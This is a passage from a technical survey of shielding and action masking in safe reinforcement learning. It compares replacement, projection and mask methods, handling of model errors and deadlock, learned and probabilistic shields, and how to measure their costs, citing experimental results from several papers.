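| Algorithm | Random replacement | Random replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) |
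| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| Average | −0.18 (8%) | −0.16 (6%) | −0.24 (37%) | −0.21 (24%) |

Random replacement did better than projection on average and needed far fewer interventions. A penalty improved the average for both methods, but not for every algorithm. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, particularly for PPO, where the standard deviation was often about 0.1.

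The fixed fallback earned less reward than random replacement with every algorithm except continuous PPO. A penalty helped most with discrete PPO, where it cut the fallback's intervention rate from 41% to 1% and raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.19. But the best replacement may depend on the task. Krasowski and colleagues cite an energy management study in which a fallback outperformed random replacement.

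Crediting only the executed action worked poorly for PPO. With random replacement, the discrete version scored −0.42 and needed the shield at 82% of steps, compared with −0.13 and 2% when the proposed action was credited. The choice made little difference for TD3 and SAC.

With projection, small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the program had to reuse an earlier solution or switch to a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designers already have a control barrier function or a predictive controller.

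Masking gave mixed results. With it, TD3 got its best score, −0.16, but continuous PPO scored only −0.43. The paper recommends masks for discrete actions, yet on the quadrotor both discrete algorithms did worse with masking than with random replacement. Discrete PPO scored −0.25 with masking and −0.13 with replacement, while DQN scored −0.15 and −0.05.

These are two small stabilisation tasks, and on the pendulum most combinations earned nearly the same reward. Jin and colleagues cite the benchmark's finding that replacement performs best, but their citation is not independent confirmation. Later experiments on masking and projection suggest that both can do better than they did here.

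### Better masks for continuous actions

A mask for continuous actions has to map the agent's whole range of actions into the permitted set, because it can't switch them off one by one. The benchmark's mask stretches or shrinks each dimension separately, which works only if the permitted set is a box. For the quadrotor in *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024), vertical movement depends on the sum of the two action values and rotation on their difference. A box fits the safe combinations of these values so badly that the researchers often could not find one. The paper proposes three masks that fit more shapes.

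The *ray mask* moves each action along a straight line towards the centre c of the permitted set:

e = c + (d_perm / d_all) · (a − c).

Here d_perm and d_all are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edges of the permitted set and the full action range. In the drone example, the permitted speeds run from −4 to 2, so c = −1. For speeds above −1, d_perm is 3 and d_all is 5. A proposal of 3 becomes −1 + (3/5) · 4 = 1.4, and a proposal of 4 becomes 2. The mask also changes some safe proposals, such as 1, which becomes 0.2. But different proposals always lead to different actions, so the agent can still learn which is best. Stolz and colleagues prove that PPO can use its ordinary gradient with this mask.

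The *generator mask* uses a *zonotope*, a symmetric shape made up of the points c + Gz, where c is the shape's center, G is a matrix, and every entry of z lies between −1 and 1. The agent chooses z, and the formula turns it into a permitted action.

The *distributional mask* comes closest to a discrete mask. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the permitted set and rescales the rest.

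Stolz and colleagues compared these masks with random replacement on four tasks, using PPO and ten seeds. In the walking task, exceeding the limit on the robot's total power ended the episode.

| Task | Share of actions permitted | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask | Random replacement | Unrestricted PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal behind an obstacle | 70% | −20 | 19 | −14 | −60 | −71 |
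| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 28% | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.80 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 25% | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| Walking robot | 8% | 1,942 | 1,444 | not tested | 235 | 1 |

These results revise the benchmark's findings on continuous masking. PPO with a mask that fits the permitted set did about as well as PPO with random replacement on the quadrotors, and much better on the other two tasks. Stolz and colleagues suggest, based on the first three tasks, that masking works better than replacement when the permitted share of actions is not too small. The walking robot doesn't fit this pattern, since it had the smallest share and masking still did much better.

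The distributional mask was impractical for the walking robot, where it took about 170 times as long as ordinary PPO. The generator mask took 1.6 times as long, the ray mask 2.7 times and random replacement 2.5 times. All three masks need a *convex* permitted set, where the straight line between any two permitted actions stays inside the set. If a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not fly straight ahead, its permitted directions form two separate sets, and these masks can't represent both.

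### Why projection needs a penalty

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse a weakness they call *action aliasing*, in which projection turns many different proposals into the same action. With a limit of 2, the drone flies at 2 whether the agent proposes 2.1 or 4. The reward is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from it which proposal was closer to being safe.

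How this affects learning depends on where the designers put the projection. If they treat it as part of the environment, they can use an ordinary learning algorithm. The algorithm's value estimate should then become flat above 2, so it gives the agent little reason to change an unsafe proposal. If the designers build the projection into the policy, the algorithm computes the gradient through it:

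change in return = (effect of e on return) × (effect of a on e) × (effect of the network's parameters on a).

Above the limit, changing a has no effect on e, so the middle term is zero and the whole gradient vanishes. With several action dimensions, only the component of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary vanishes.

A penalty proportional to the correction restores the missing information. If the reward falls by k · |a − e|, a proposal of 3 is penalised by k and a proposal of 4 by 2k, so the agent learns to move towards 2. A constant penalty is the same for both proposals, but it can still help an agent whose proposals fall on both sides of the limit. This may be why even a constant penalty improved results in the benchmark. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often did better than constant penalties or no penalty, including in tests on real quadrotors.

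They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same wherever the designers put the projection. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was in the policy. With suitable penalties or extra loss terms, however, the policy version matched or beat the improved environment version on a range of tasks. Projection may therefore have performed poorly in the benchmark partly because of how the agents learned from it.

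### Checking that a safe action always exists

Replacement, projection and masking all need at least one permitted action. The safety game guarantees this for a finite model. With continuous states and actions, designers need another way to check that a permitted action exists.

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) call a specification *realizable* if, for every possible sensor reading and every state of the shield, some action satisfies it. They write specifications in an extension of LTL that allows real numbers, and a program checks realizability before the shield is used.

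Their main example is a wheeled robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A shield that only prevented collisions sometimes left the robot moving back and forth until time ran out, so the researchers added a rule against repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. The program divides positions and actions into cells and treats two actions in the same cell as repeats. If the cells are large or the rule covers many steps, it can block every safe action.

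Testing did not always reveal that the robot could run out of safe actions. With the longest memory and the smallest action cells, it never ran out in 500 test episodes, but the realizability check showed that it could.

With a realizable version of the rules, the shield cut one fully trained agent's collision rate from 3% of runs to zero. The agent's success rate rose from 87% to 92% when the shield also prevented loops and chose the safe turn closest to the agent's proposal. Without the shield, another agent that had no access to its distance sensors collided in 78% of runs and succeeded in 22%. The same shield raised its success rate to 69% and cut its collision rate to about 1%. The remaining collisions happened because the shield's own sensors did not cover every direction, and Kim and colleagues say more sensors would prevent them.

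The shield was added only after training, so the results don't show how using it during training would affect learning. Computing a replacement action fast enough for real-time control also remains an open problem.

### Choosing a method

For a short list of discrete actions, a pre-shield is a good starting point because designers don't have to choose a replacement action or decide which action to credit with the reward. Given the quadrotor results, random replacement with a penalty is also worth testing. A post-shield with a fixed fallback is better if checking every action takes too long or if the agent has already finished training.

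For continuous actions, a ray or generator mask works well if the permitted set is convex and quick to compute. If the set is in separate pieces, random replacement can still work, provided the program can sample from every piece. Projection makes sense for designers who already have a control barrier function or a predictive controller. They should add a penalty proportional to the correction and keep a fallback for steps where the optimisation fails.

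With PPO and other on-policy algorithms, the update should credit the reward to the action the agent proposed, usually with a penalty when the shield intervenes. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from the executed action. A penalty can make results worse, as it did in Alshiekh and colleagues' grid world, so designers should compare runs with and without one.

If the safety rule depends on past events, as the tank's three-second rule does, the agent should observe the shield's state. If the rule also uses continuous measurements, designers should check that it is realizable before training begins, because even hundreds of successful test runs can miss a state with no safe action.

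## When the model is wrong or no action is safe

A shield's guarantees hold only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, a single violation of the abstraction moves the safety game to the paradise state, from which every action leads to a winning state. The shield then permits every action.

Suppose someone opens a second tap on the hot-water tank while the valve is closed, and the level falls from 50 litres to 48 in one second. The abstraction allows a fall of at most 1 litre per second. The tank is in no danger yet, but from then on the agent may open the valve at 99 litres, close it at 1 litre or switch it every second.

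Mismatches between the model and the environment must count as wins in the proof, because otherwise no action would ever be safe. But the proof doesn't cover what happens after a mismatch, so designers can substitute a safer response without weakening the guarantee.

The shield already tracks the abstraction's state, so it can detect a mismatch with little extra computation. It should then raise an alarm, take control from the agent and start a fallback. The fallback can't rely on the model that has just failed. For example, a drone could land, and a tank could have an overflow pipe that works at any inflow.

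Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) builds this kind of monitor into the learning process. While the observations fit a formally verified model, the agent may take only actions proven safe in that model. When they no longer fit, the agent gives up on efficiency and tries to return to conditions that the model covers. The safety proof applies only while the model fits, so nothing guarantees that the agent will return safely.

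A monitor can also react too late. Suppose the second tap raises the total outflow to 2 litres per second while the open valve lets in 2. The level stays constant, which the abstraction allows, so the monitor detects nothing. With the tank at 4 litres, the shield lets the agent close the valve. One second later the level is 2 litres and the alarm goes off. If the inflow available through the valve has meanwhile dropped to 1 litre per second, reopening the valve at once will still leave the tank empty two seconds later.

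### Wrong dynamics, wrong readings and hidden state

The second tap is an error in the *dynamics*, because the environment does something that the model rules out. Such errors often show up in the readings, even if late.

Errors in perception can be harder to detect. Suppose the tank's level sensor is stuck at 50 litres. The abstraction always allows the level to stay the same for another second, whether the valve is open or closed, so the readings never contradict it. The shield will let the agent keep the valve open until the tank overflows. To catch this fault, designers would need a second sensor or a check that the reading changes occasionally.

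A safety margin is enough if the error has a known limit. If a sensor is accurate to within 2 litres, a reading of 91 could mean a true level of 93, the highest at which the agent may open the valve. The shield should therefore forbid opening the valve at readings above 91 instead of 93, and closing it at readings below 6 instead of 4.

The third kind of error comes from *hidden state*, which affects safety but which the shield cannot observe. A *partially observable MDP* models this by giving the agent an observation in place of the state, and several states can produce the same observation. Suppose a drone in a narrow passage can fly north or south, but fog prevents it from detecting which of two cells it is in. One cell has a building to the north, and the other has one to the south. Each cell has a safe action, but neither action is safe in both cells.

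To avoid such situations, a shield has to keep track of every state the drone could be in. An action that is safe in each of those states might still lead into the ambiguous pair of cells, so the algorithm has to work backwards over *sets* of possible states. With n states there can be up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets, which is more than a million for 20 cells. Shields for partially observable MDPs exist, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that they too require known dynamics.

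### Learning a shield from failures

If nobody can write down a model, the shield could learn from the agent's mistakes. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) uses the simplest method, which is to store each catastrophic action in a table with the state where it was taken. The shield blocks that action in that state from then on. If the table rules out every action in a state, a default policy takes over.

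This guarantees that the agent never repeats a mistake, but it has to make each one once. With 1,000 catastrophic combinations, there could be 1,000 accidents. Agents can share a table, so that after one car crashes, the whole fleet avoids the same mistake.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions, which Shperberg and colleagues call strong: the environment is discrete, the table fits in memory, and the agent learns at once which action was the mistake. The last assumption is the most demanding. If a car skids off a cliff, the fatal mistake may have happened ten seconds earlier, and blocking only the last action would not prevent the crash. In a safety game, the backward computation finds the earlier mistake. Without a model, someone has to find it by replaying the accident in a simulator or investigating it, as experts do after plane crashes.

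Shperberg and colleagues tested the table with PPO on a grid where tiles sometimes turn into lava. The reward for reaching the goal was 10 points, and the penalty for stepping into lava was 1,000. Only the agent with the table reliably learned the best route. Ordinary PPO mostly learned to stay still, probably because it kept repeating heavily penalized mistakes. An algorithm designed to avoid rare bad outcomes made fewer mistakes than the agent with the table, but only because it hardly moved. When ten agents shared a table, they learned the best route about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

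The table doesn't cover mistakes that only resemble earlier ones. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, address this by learning a model from recorded runs. Their program arranges the runs in a tree, where each node is a history of events, and then merges nodes whose recorded futures agree. If an action led to a crash after one history, the shield also blocks it after every history merged with that one.

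The standard algorithm merges two nodes unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training there is little data, so it can merge nodes that should stay separate, which makes the shield block safe actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two nodes only if they share a sufficiently long continuation. They also treat the result of an untried action as safe, because the agent could otherwise never explore.

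They trained agents on seven tasks, with 30 runs for each setting. The table gives the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour, such as hitting a wall, and the average reward of the best controller from each run.

| Task | Undesired episodes, no shield | Undesired episodes, learned shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, learned shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,723 | 38 | −148 | −93 |
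| Water tank | 1,884 | 177 | 919 | 922 |
| Walking along a cliff | 1,493 | 478 | −69 | −66 |
| Car racing | 180 | 42 | 376 | 622 |
| Walking on a pavement | 374 | 273 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Driving round a block | 6,403 | 5,662 | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| Avoiding another robot | 6,996 | 5,623 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

The learned shield reduced undesired episodes in every task, but never to zero. In the pavement and robot tasks it also lowered the reward, probably because the program had generalised too far and blocked useful exploration. Another possible weakness of the pavement shield was that it got its labels from the colours of certain pixels in the camera image.

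Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned model includes everything the real system can do. With enough exploration and long enough episodes, the model eventually includes all of this behavior for the actions the shield permits. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover early training, when the agent most needs protection. The proof also holds only if the shield can observe every outside influence, such as the tank's exact inflow. For a system that could hurt someone, a learned shield can supplement a hand-built one but not replace it.

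### Planning for the worst plausible probabilities

Probabilistic shields rely on the probability of each outcome, and estimates from data can be too low. Suppose the wind blows a drone off course in 5 of 100 trial flights. The best single estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. If the risk threshold is 6%, a shield that uses the single estimate would permit the flight, while one that uses the upper end of the interval would block it. With 500 such events in 10,000 flights, the interval stays within half a percentage point of 5%, so both shields would permit the flight.

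In June 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published a shield based on such intervals. It works in three steps:

1. A program samples every action in every state, between 10 and 20,000 times each, and computes an interval for each transition probability.
2. It computes β(s), the upper bound on unavoidable risk from the group's 2025 method, for the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. Outside violating states, β(s) ≥ minₐ max Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′), where the maximum is over all probabilities within the intervals.
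3. The agent trains with a risk budget, as before, but the expected next budget must not exceed the current one even under the worst probabilities.

The 95% confidence applies to the whole model, so each interval has to be wider than in the drone example. With 1,000 uncertain transitions, each interval needs a confidence of 99.995%. Every policy that obeys the shield is guaranteed to respect the risk limit, including during training, as long as all the intervals contain the true probabilities.

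Designers using the method must also know which transitions are possible, or a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. Even if a drone meets no gusts in 10,000 flights, gusts may still be possible. The samples must come from the conditions in which the agent will operate. In the experiments, they came from a simulator, where crashes are harmless. Designers who have to collect them in the real world still face the original problem of exploring safely.

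The safety guarantee still holds if the model leaves out details, as long as its intervals cover the behaviour that matters for safety. The second guarantee, that the shield reduces reward only slightly, also requires the sequence of simplified states to reveal the true state. Otherwise, a good policy might depend on differences that the shield cannot observe. Hidden details can therefore make the shield too strict even when it is safe.

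The six test environments were two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. In the first streaming task, the agent has to keep a buffer from emptying, but it should use the fast download no more than 50 times in 100 steps. In one version of the bomb grid, an agent that hits a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step. In the second version of Pac-Man, the player's moves sometimes go wrong.

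The robust shields met the required safety level whenever the program could build them. When samples were scarce, shields based on single estimates often missed that level, although their agents frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields were then much stricter than necessary, and their agents earned less. In the harder Pac-Man task, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With enough data, rewards came close to those under a shield built from the true probabilities.

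Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety as the share of 15 evaluation episodes that satisfied the rule, averaged over three random seeds. Fifteen episodes are too few to test a 5% limit, since an agent that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing all 15 without a violation. The main evidence for the robust shield is therefore the proof. The experiments are stronger evidence against single estimates, which failed often enough to be detected even in small samples.

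### Updating the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues collect the data while the agent trains. Designers need to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The method counts the outcomes of the agent's actions and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits actions with a risk of at most 5% over 100 steps. If there are none, it permits actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

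A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement. It blocks untried actions as well as those known to be dangerous, because the worst case looks bad for both. The agent then never collects the data that would show an untried action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, at 5% of steps. When they limited exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

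These random steps rule out any strict guarantee during training. In a 20-step episode, the chance of at least one unshielded choice is 64%. That may be acceptable for a robot that can bump into things, but not for a drone next to a building.

The table shows the results of the default version after training, averaged over 100 runs. The last column is the probability that an episode with the final policy includes a violation.

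| Environment | Main danger | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Slipping towards a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Falling into a hole | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | A profitable road with a risk at every step | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | A pull towards a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the agent earned a reward of 9.57 at the crossroads but had violations in 40.1% of episodes. In the gravity environment, it earned 30.35 with violations in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield that knew the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 in the gravity environment and had violations in 4.5% of episodes. Having to learn the probabilities reduced that reward by more than half. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the fully informed one.

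The aircraft result exceeds the 5% threshold because the shield rarely found an action that met it and mostly used its fallback. The shield's caution also kept the agent on its first route when a safer one existed. The agent had flown the first route often, so the program had narrow intervals for it, while the safer but less familiar route still looked worse.

Each update also changes which actions are available, but the shield must stay the same for learning to converge. Rewards dropped after the first update in three environments and then recovered. Updating more often did not reliably help. With an update every 250 episodes, reward in the antlion environment fell from 5.27 to −10.74 and violations rose to 9.7%, while reward in the sinkholes environment rose to 78.71. Designers would have to tune the interval for each task, preferably in simulation.

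If a simulator or past data can supply enough samples, the robust method is the better choice because its guarantee covers training. The adaptive method suits tasks where the data can only come from the agent and occasional violations are tolerable.

### Deadlock

A shield is in *deadlock* when it blocks every available action. The safety game rules this out if the model is correct, but a modelling error can cause it.

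*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mine pump. When the water is high, the pump must run at the next step, or the mine may flood. When there is methane, the pump must be off at the next step, because running it could cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the pump has to be both on and off, so either action breaks a rule.

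Every shield needs a rule for what to do when no action is safe. Letting the agent's action through is the easiest to program, but it removes protection when the danger is greatest. Taking the least risky action is better if the shield can still estimate the risks. If the model has failed, those estimates may be worthless, and a fallback that the designers have tested separately is safer. For the mine, the designers would have to decide in advance whether a flood is worse than an explosion.

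### Stalling and liveness

A shield can also leave the agent with safe actions that never complete the task. For example, a drone could hover outside a building forever.

A *liveness property* is a rule that something good must eventually happen, such as "the drone eventually delivers the package." A shield checks one action at a time, and no single action breaks such a rule. A drone that hovers for another second can still deliver the package later, so the shield should not block hovering. This is true every second, so the drone can delay forever without taking any action that the shield should have blocked.

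Adding a deadline would turn the rule into a safety property. But the environment may be able to delay the drone past any reasonable deadline, for instance through a strong headwind, in which case no state is safe.

Georgescu and colleagues use a weaker requirement, that the goal always stays within reach. Their shield blocks any action that would let the environment prevent the goal forever. Whether the agent then achieves the goal depends on the reward and the training. For the drone, such a shield would block a detour that leaves too little battery to reach the target, but would still permit hovering while there is battery to spare.

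Keeping a goal reachable may require further assumptions about the environment. Suppose the mine's operators want high water always to recede eventually. If methane never clears, the pump can never run, so no controller can guarantee this. Georgescu and colleagues add the assumption that methane will repeatedly clear for at least two steps in a row, which gives the pump time to lower the water. A monitor can't prove this assumption false, because the methane might still clear later. It can only warn the operators that they have been waiting unusually long.

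### Repairing the specification

The same paper describes a way to continue after an assumption fails. The specification has two parts: *assumptions* about the environment and *guarantees* that the agent must meet if the assumptions hold. A monitor compares every step with the assumptions. When it detects a violation, the program pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow the events that have just occurred.
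2. A second program checks whether a controller could still meet every guarantee. If so, it computes a new shield.
3. If not, it finds a way for the environment to force a violation, and the learning program weakens the guarantees until this no longer counts as one. The two programs repeat this until some controller can meet the guarantees that remain.

In the mine, the repair drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide. The two guarantees now conflict, so one must be weakened. The repaired specification requires the pump to run when the water is high *and there is no methane*. Georgescu and colleagues chose this repair because they consider an explosion the greater danger, but allowing the pump to run in methane would also resolve the conflict. Designers who use the method should therefore rank the guarantees beforehand.

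In the experiments, agents trained in a mine where the original assumption held and then worked in one where it failed. The table gives the average reward in the second mine and the share of episodes that satisfied the repaired guarantees.

| Controller | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN, original shield, agent's action let through in deadlock | −747 | 0% |
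| DQN with automatic repair | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

The agent with automatic repair earned almost as much as the one whose shield let actions through, and much more than the fixed controller, which could not learn when pumping was cheap. The repair agent's perfect score means only that it obeyed the weakened rules. High water during a methane leak did not count as a failure, even though the original specification had forbidden leaving the pump off.

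In the second experiment, the submarine in Seaquest used one unit of oxygen per step during training, but in the test the rate doubled once the supply had fallen to 48 units. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and dropped the requirement to keep reaching divers at some depths. Agents with automatic repair never ran out of oxygen, while those with the original shield almost always did. The agents with repair earned an average reward of 58.8, compared with 75.6 for agents whose shield had included the faster rate from the start. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also kept enough oxygen but earned only about 20.

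The repair succeeded partly because the change came early enough. The submarine can be at most 92 units deep and rises 4 units per step, so it needs up to 23 steps to surface. At the faster rate, this uses 46 of its remaining 48 units of oxygen. If the rate had doubled at 40 units instead, a submarine at the bottom would have run out of oxygen after 20 steps, whatever the repaired specification required.

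## What masks and shields cost, and where they are used

A mask or shield can require design work before training, add computing time, slow learning and lower the final reward. These drawbacks need separate measurements because reducing one can increase another. For example, a more detailed model takes longer to write and to compute with, but it lets the shield permit more actions, which can raise the reward.

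| Cost | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling work | Hours spent writing, checking and updating the rule and the model | Hours spent tuning a penalty |
| Computing time | Time to build the shield, longest delay at any step, memory | Time available between decisions |
| Learning speed | Steps in the environment until the agent reaches a given reward | An unshielded agent and an agent with penalties |
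| Final reward | Reward for the task alone, with violations counted separately | The best policy that obeys the rule |

Learning speed should be measured in steps rather than episodes. When Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake, the shield prevented many early losses, so the shielded agents' first games lasted longer. Comparing agents by number of games would have favoured the shield, because shielded agents gained more experience from each game.

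### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline for a shielded agent is an unshielded one, which may get more reward only because it breaks the rule. If the baseline agent is penalized for breaking the rule, its score includes those penalties, so the shielded agent can score higher without doing the task any better.

The best policy that obeys the rule is a fairer standard for the final reward. It splits the total loss into three parts:

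R_free − R_learned = (R_free − R_rule) + (R_rule − R_shield) + (R_shield − R_learned)

Here R_free is the highest possible reward without any rule, R_rule is the highest reward of any policy that obeys the rule, R_shield is the highest reward the shield allows, and R_learned is what the trained agent earns. The first part is the reward lost by obeying the rule, which is the same for every method of enforcing it. The second part is lost because the shield blocks some safe behaviour, and the third because of what the agent has failed to learn.

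In the gravity environment of Brorholt and colleagues, the reward fell from 30.35 without a shield to 19.86 with a shield that knew the true probabilities, and to 8.27 with one that had to estimate them. If 19.86 is close to the best reward possible under the safety rule, the rule accounts for about 10.5 points of the drop and the lack of knowledge for another 11.6. A reader who compared the estimating shield only with the unshielded agent would attribute all 22 points to the shield.

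In a small environment with a known model, designers can find the best rule-obeying policy by deleting the forbidden actions and solving what remains with standard planning algorithms. This is usually impossible in a large environment, where designers can instead use the best result from a much longer training run, although a better safe policy may exist.

### When shielded agents learn faster

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid worlds, a driving task, the game Seaquest and the hot-water tank. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in all four domains and learned faster in most of them.

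In one 9 × 9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The researchers compared an ordinary agent, an agent that received large penalties for unsafe actions, and a shielded agent that ranked three actions at each step. The ordinary and shielded agents both reached the maximum reward, but the shielded agent reached it sooner. The agent with large penalties never reached it.

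In the driving task, a deep Q-network chose one of eight headings for a car circling a block. The unshielded agent improved steadily but was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The shielded agent learned faster and never crashed. It earned more reward partly because it avoided the crash penalty, and partly because each crash restarted the unshielded agent's car and cut its practice short.

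A shield helps most when avoiding danger is the hardest part of the task. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to avoid another aircraft. The designers computed the shield as if the other aircraft were trying to cause a collision. Because the shield handled collision avoidance, the shielded agent only had to learn the route. Averaged over five runs, it reached its final reward in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took, although the unshielded agent eventually caught up.

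An unshielded agent does not always come to perform as well as a shielded one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar task in which an agent must reach a goal while avoiding a patrolling opponent. Over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent's reward stayed low and the opponent kept catching it.

Shields also speed up learning when rewards are rare and a violation ends the episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this in six tasks where the agent could not observe its exact state. In one, a maze with hidden traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. A policy gradient algorithm learns from the rewards it happens to find,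 so the shielded agent had useful experience from the start. Across the six tasks, unshielded agents averaged 3,153 violations in 5,000 training episodes, with at most one possible per episode, while shielded agents had none.

The results were similar in Snake. With a simple learning algorithm, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 games after training, compared with 54 for the unshielded agent. The shield stayed on during these games, so the difference includes its direct protection as well as any improvement in what the agent had learned.

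### When a shield makes little difference

In Seaquest, the shield did not change the agent's score. Its rules cover only when the submarine surfaces, so the agent still had to learn to collect divers and dodge or destroy enemies, which make up most of the game.

Carr and colleagues found that shielding had little benefit in a task called Evade, in which an agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The shield often blocked nothing. When it did block a move, the agent could usually make another that was just as good, or scan the grid to locate the robot. Many of the blocked moves also carried only a tiny risk, so an unshielded agent could usually make them safely.

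The reward in Evade was also hard to find. An agent acting at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The shield kept the agent away from dead ends but did not guide it toward the door, so it still needed many episodes to find its first reward.

Even when a shield speeds up training, the final policy may be no better. Könighofer and colleagues trained four deep Q-learning agents to win at Snake by cutting off their opponent, one without a shield and three with different versions of a shield. They then gave all four the same strict shield for 1,000 games each. The agent trained without a shield won 913 games, and the others won between 906 and 925. When it played without a shield, the first agent won 870. In this experiment, nearly all of the final benefit came from using the shield during play.

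If a simulator makes early mistakes harmless, designers can train without a shield and add one afterwards. They lose the faster learning that comes from training with a shield, but they can use any training software and postpone the modelling work until they know the agent is worth deploying.

### When obeying the rule takes longer

Carr and colleagues also describe a task, Refuel, in which a shield can lower the reward. A rover must cross a 6 × 6 grid from one corner to the other. Its battery holds at most eight units of energy, and it can recharge only at certain stations. Each move covers an uncertain distance, and the rover's readings of its position and battery level are noisy. Reaching the far corner earns 10 points, and a collision or an empty battery ends the episode.

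The rover can cross safely only if its moves happen to go well. The shield makes the rover go back and recharge just before it gets too far from a station to return. The rover may need several attempts before it can continue to the goal.

In an experiment that varied the maximum episode length, the shielded agent never reached the goal when episodes were very short. The unshielded agent carried on, risking running out of energy, and often arrived in under 13 steps. It therefore earned more reward, although it broke the safety rule. The difference disappeared as episodes became longer.

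A shielded agent is more likely to reach its goal when it has more steps, because it can make more attempts. Suppose, as a simplification, that each attempt takes ten steps and succeeds 20% of the time. An agent with 13 steps has time for one attempt, while an agent with 100 steps has time for ten, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The shield guarantees that a sufficiently varied policy will eventually reach the goal, but sets no limit on how long this takes.

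The reward in Refuel also understated the harm of an empty battery. The agent lost only the rest of the episode, whereas a real rover might be lost for good. If no safe policy can cross in 13 steps, the drop in reward comes from the safety rule itself, and a better shield would not reduce it. The designers would have to allow more time, add a charging station or accept some risk.

A strict risk threshold can cause a similar loss in competitive tasks. In one Snake experiment, the agent earned slightly lower rewards during training with a shield that allowed at most a 1% risk than with one that allowed 50%, when both shields penalised it for blocked actions. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first. A threshold of zero also lowered the reward on the drone's windy map.

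### When the shield starts too early

Any shield that learns its model during training, like the adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues, can block the exploration that would improve the model. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) studies agents that learn to predict the results of their actions. Its *latent shield* samples several predicted futures and replaces the action if too many of them contain a violation.

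The predictions are poor at the start of training. In the worst case, the model labels every state unsafe, and the shield overrides every action the agent proposes.

He and colleagues therefore introduced the shield gradually. In a navigation task, they left it off for the first 10 episodes, then turned it on in every third episode, then in every second, and kept it on after episode 30. They compared the first 100 training episodes of five agents with this schedule and five without it. Both groups started with about the same reward, but the agents with the schedule consistently received more afterwards.

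The schedule leaves the agent unprotected when it makes the most mistakes, so it suits a simulator better than a real machine. A shield built from a correct model can protect the agent from the first step.

The researchers also compared the latent shield with one that runs the simulator itself a few steps ahead. The table gives the average reward after training, with violations per episode in brackets. In the cliff task, a car has to stop as close to the edge as possible, and its controls sometimes stick.

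| Task | No shield | Latent shield | Simulator shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 13,148 (2.25) | 15,067 (0.30) | 12,468 (0) |
| Randomly generated grids | 6,825 (33.7) | 8,084 (4.50) | 1,938 (0) |
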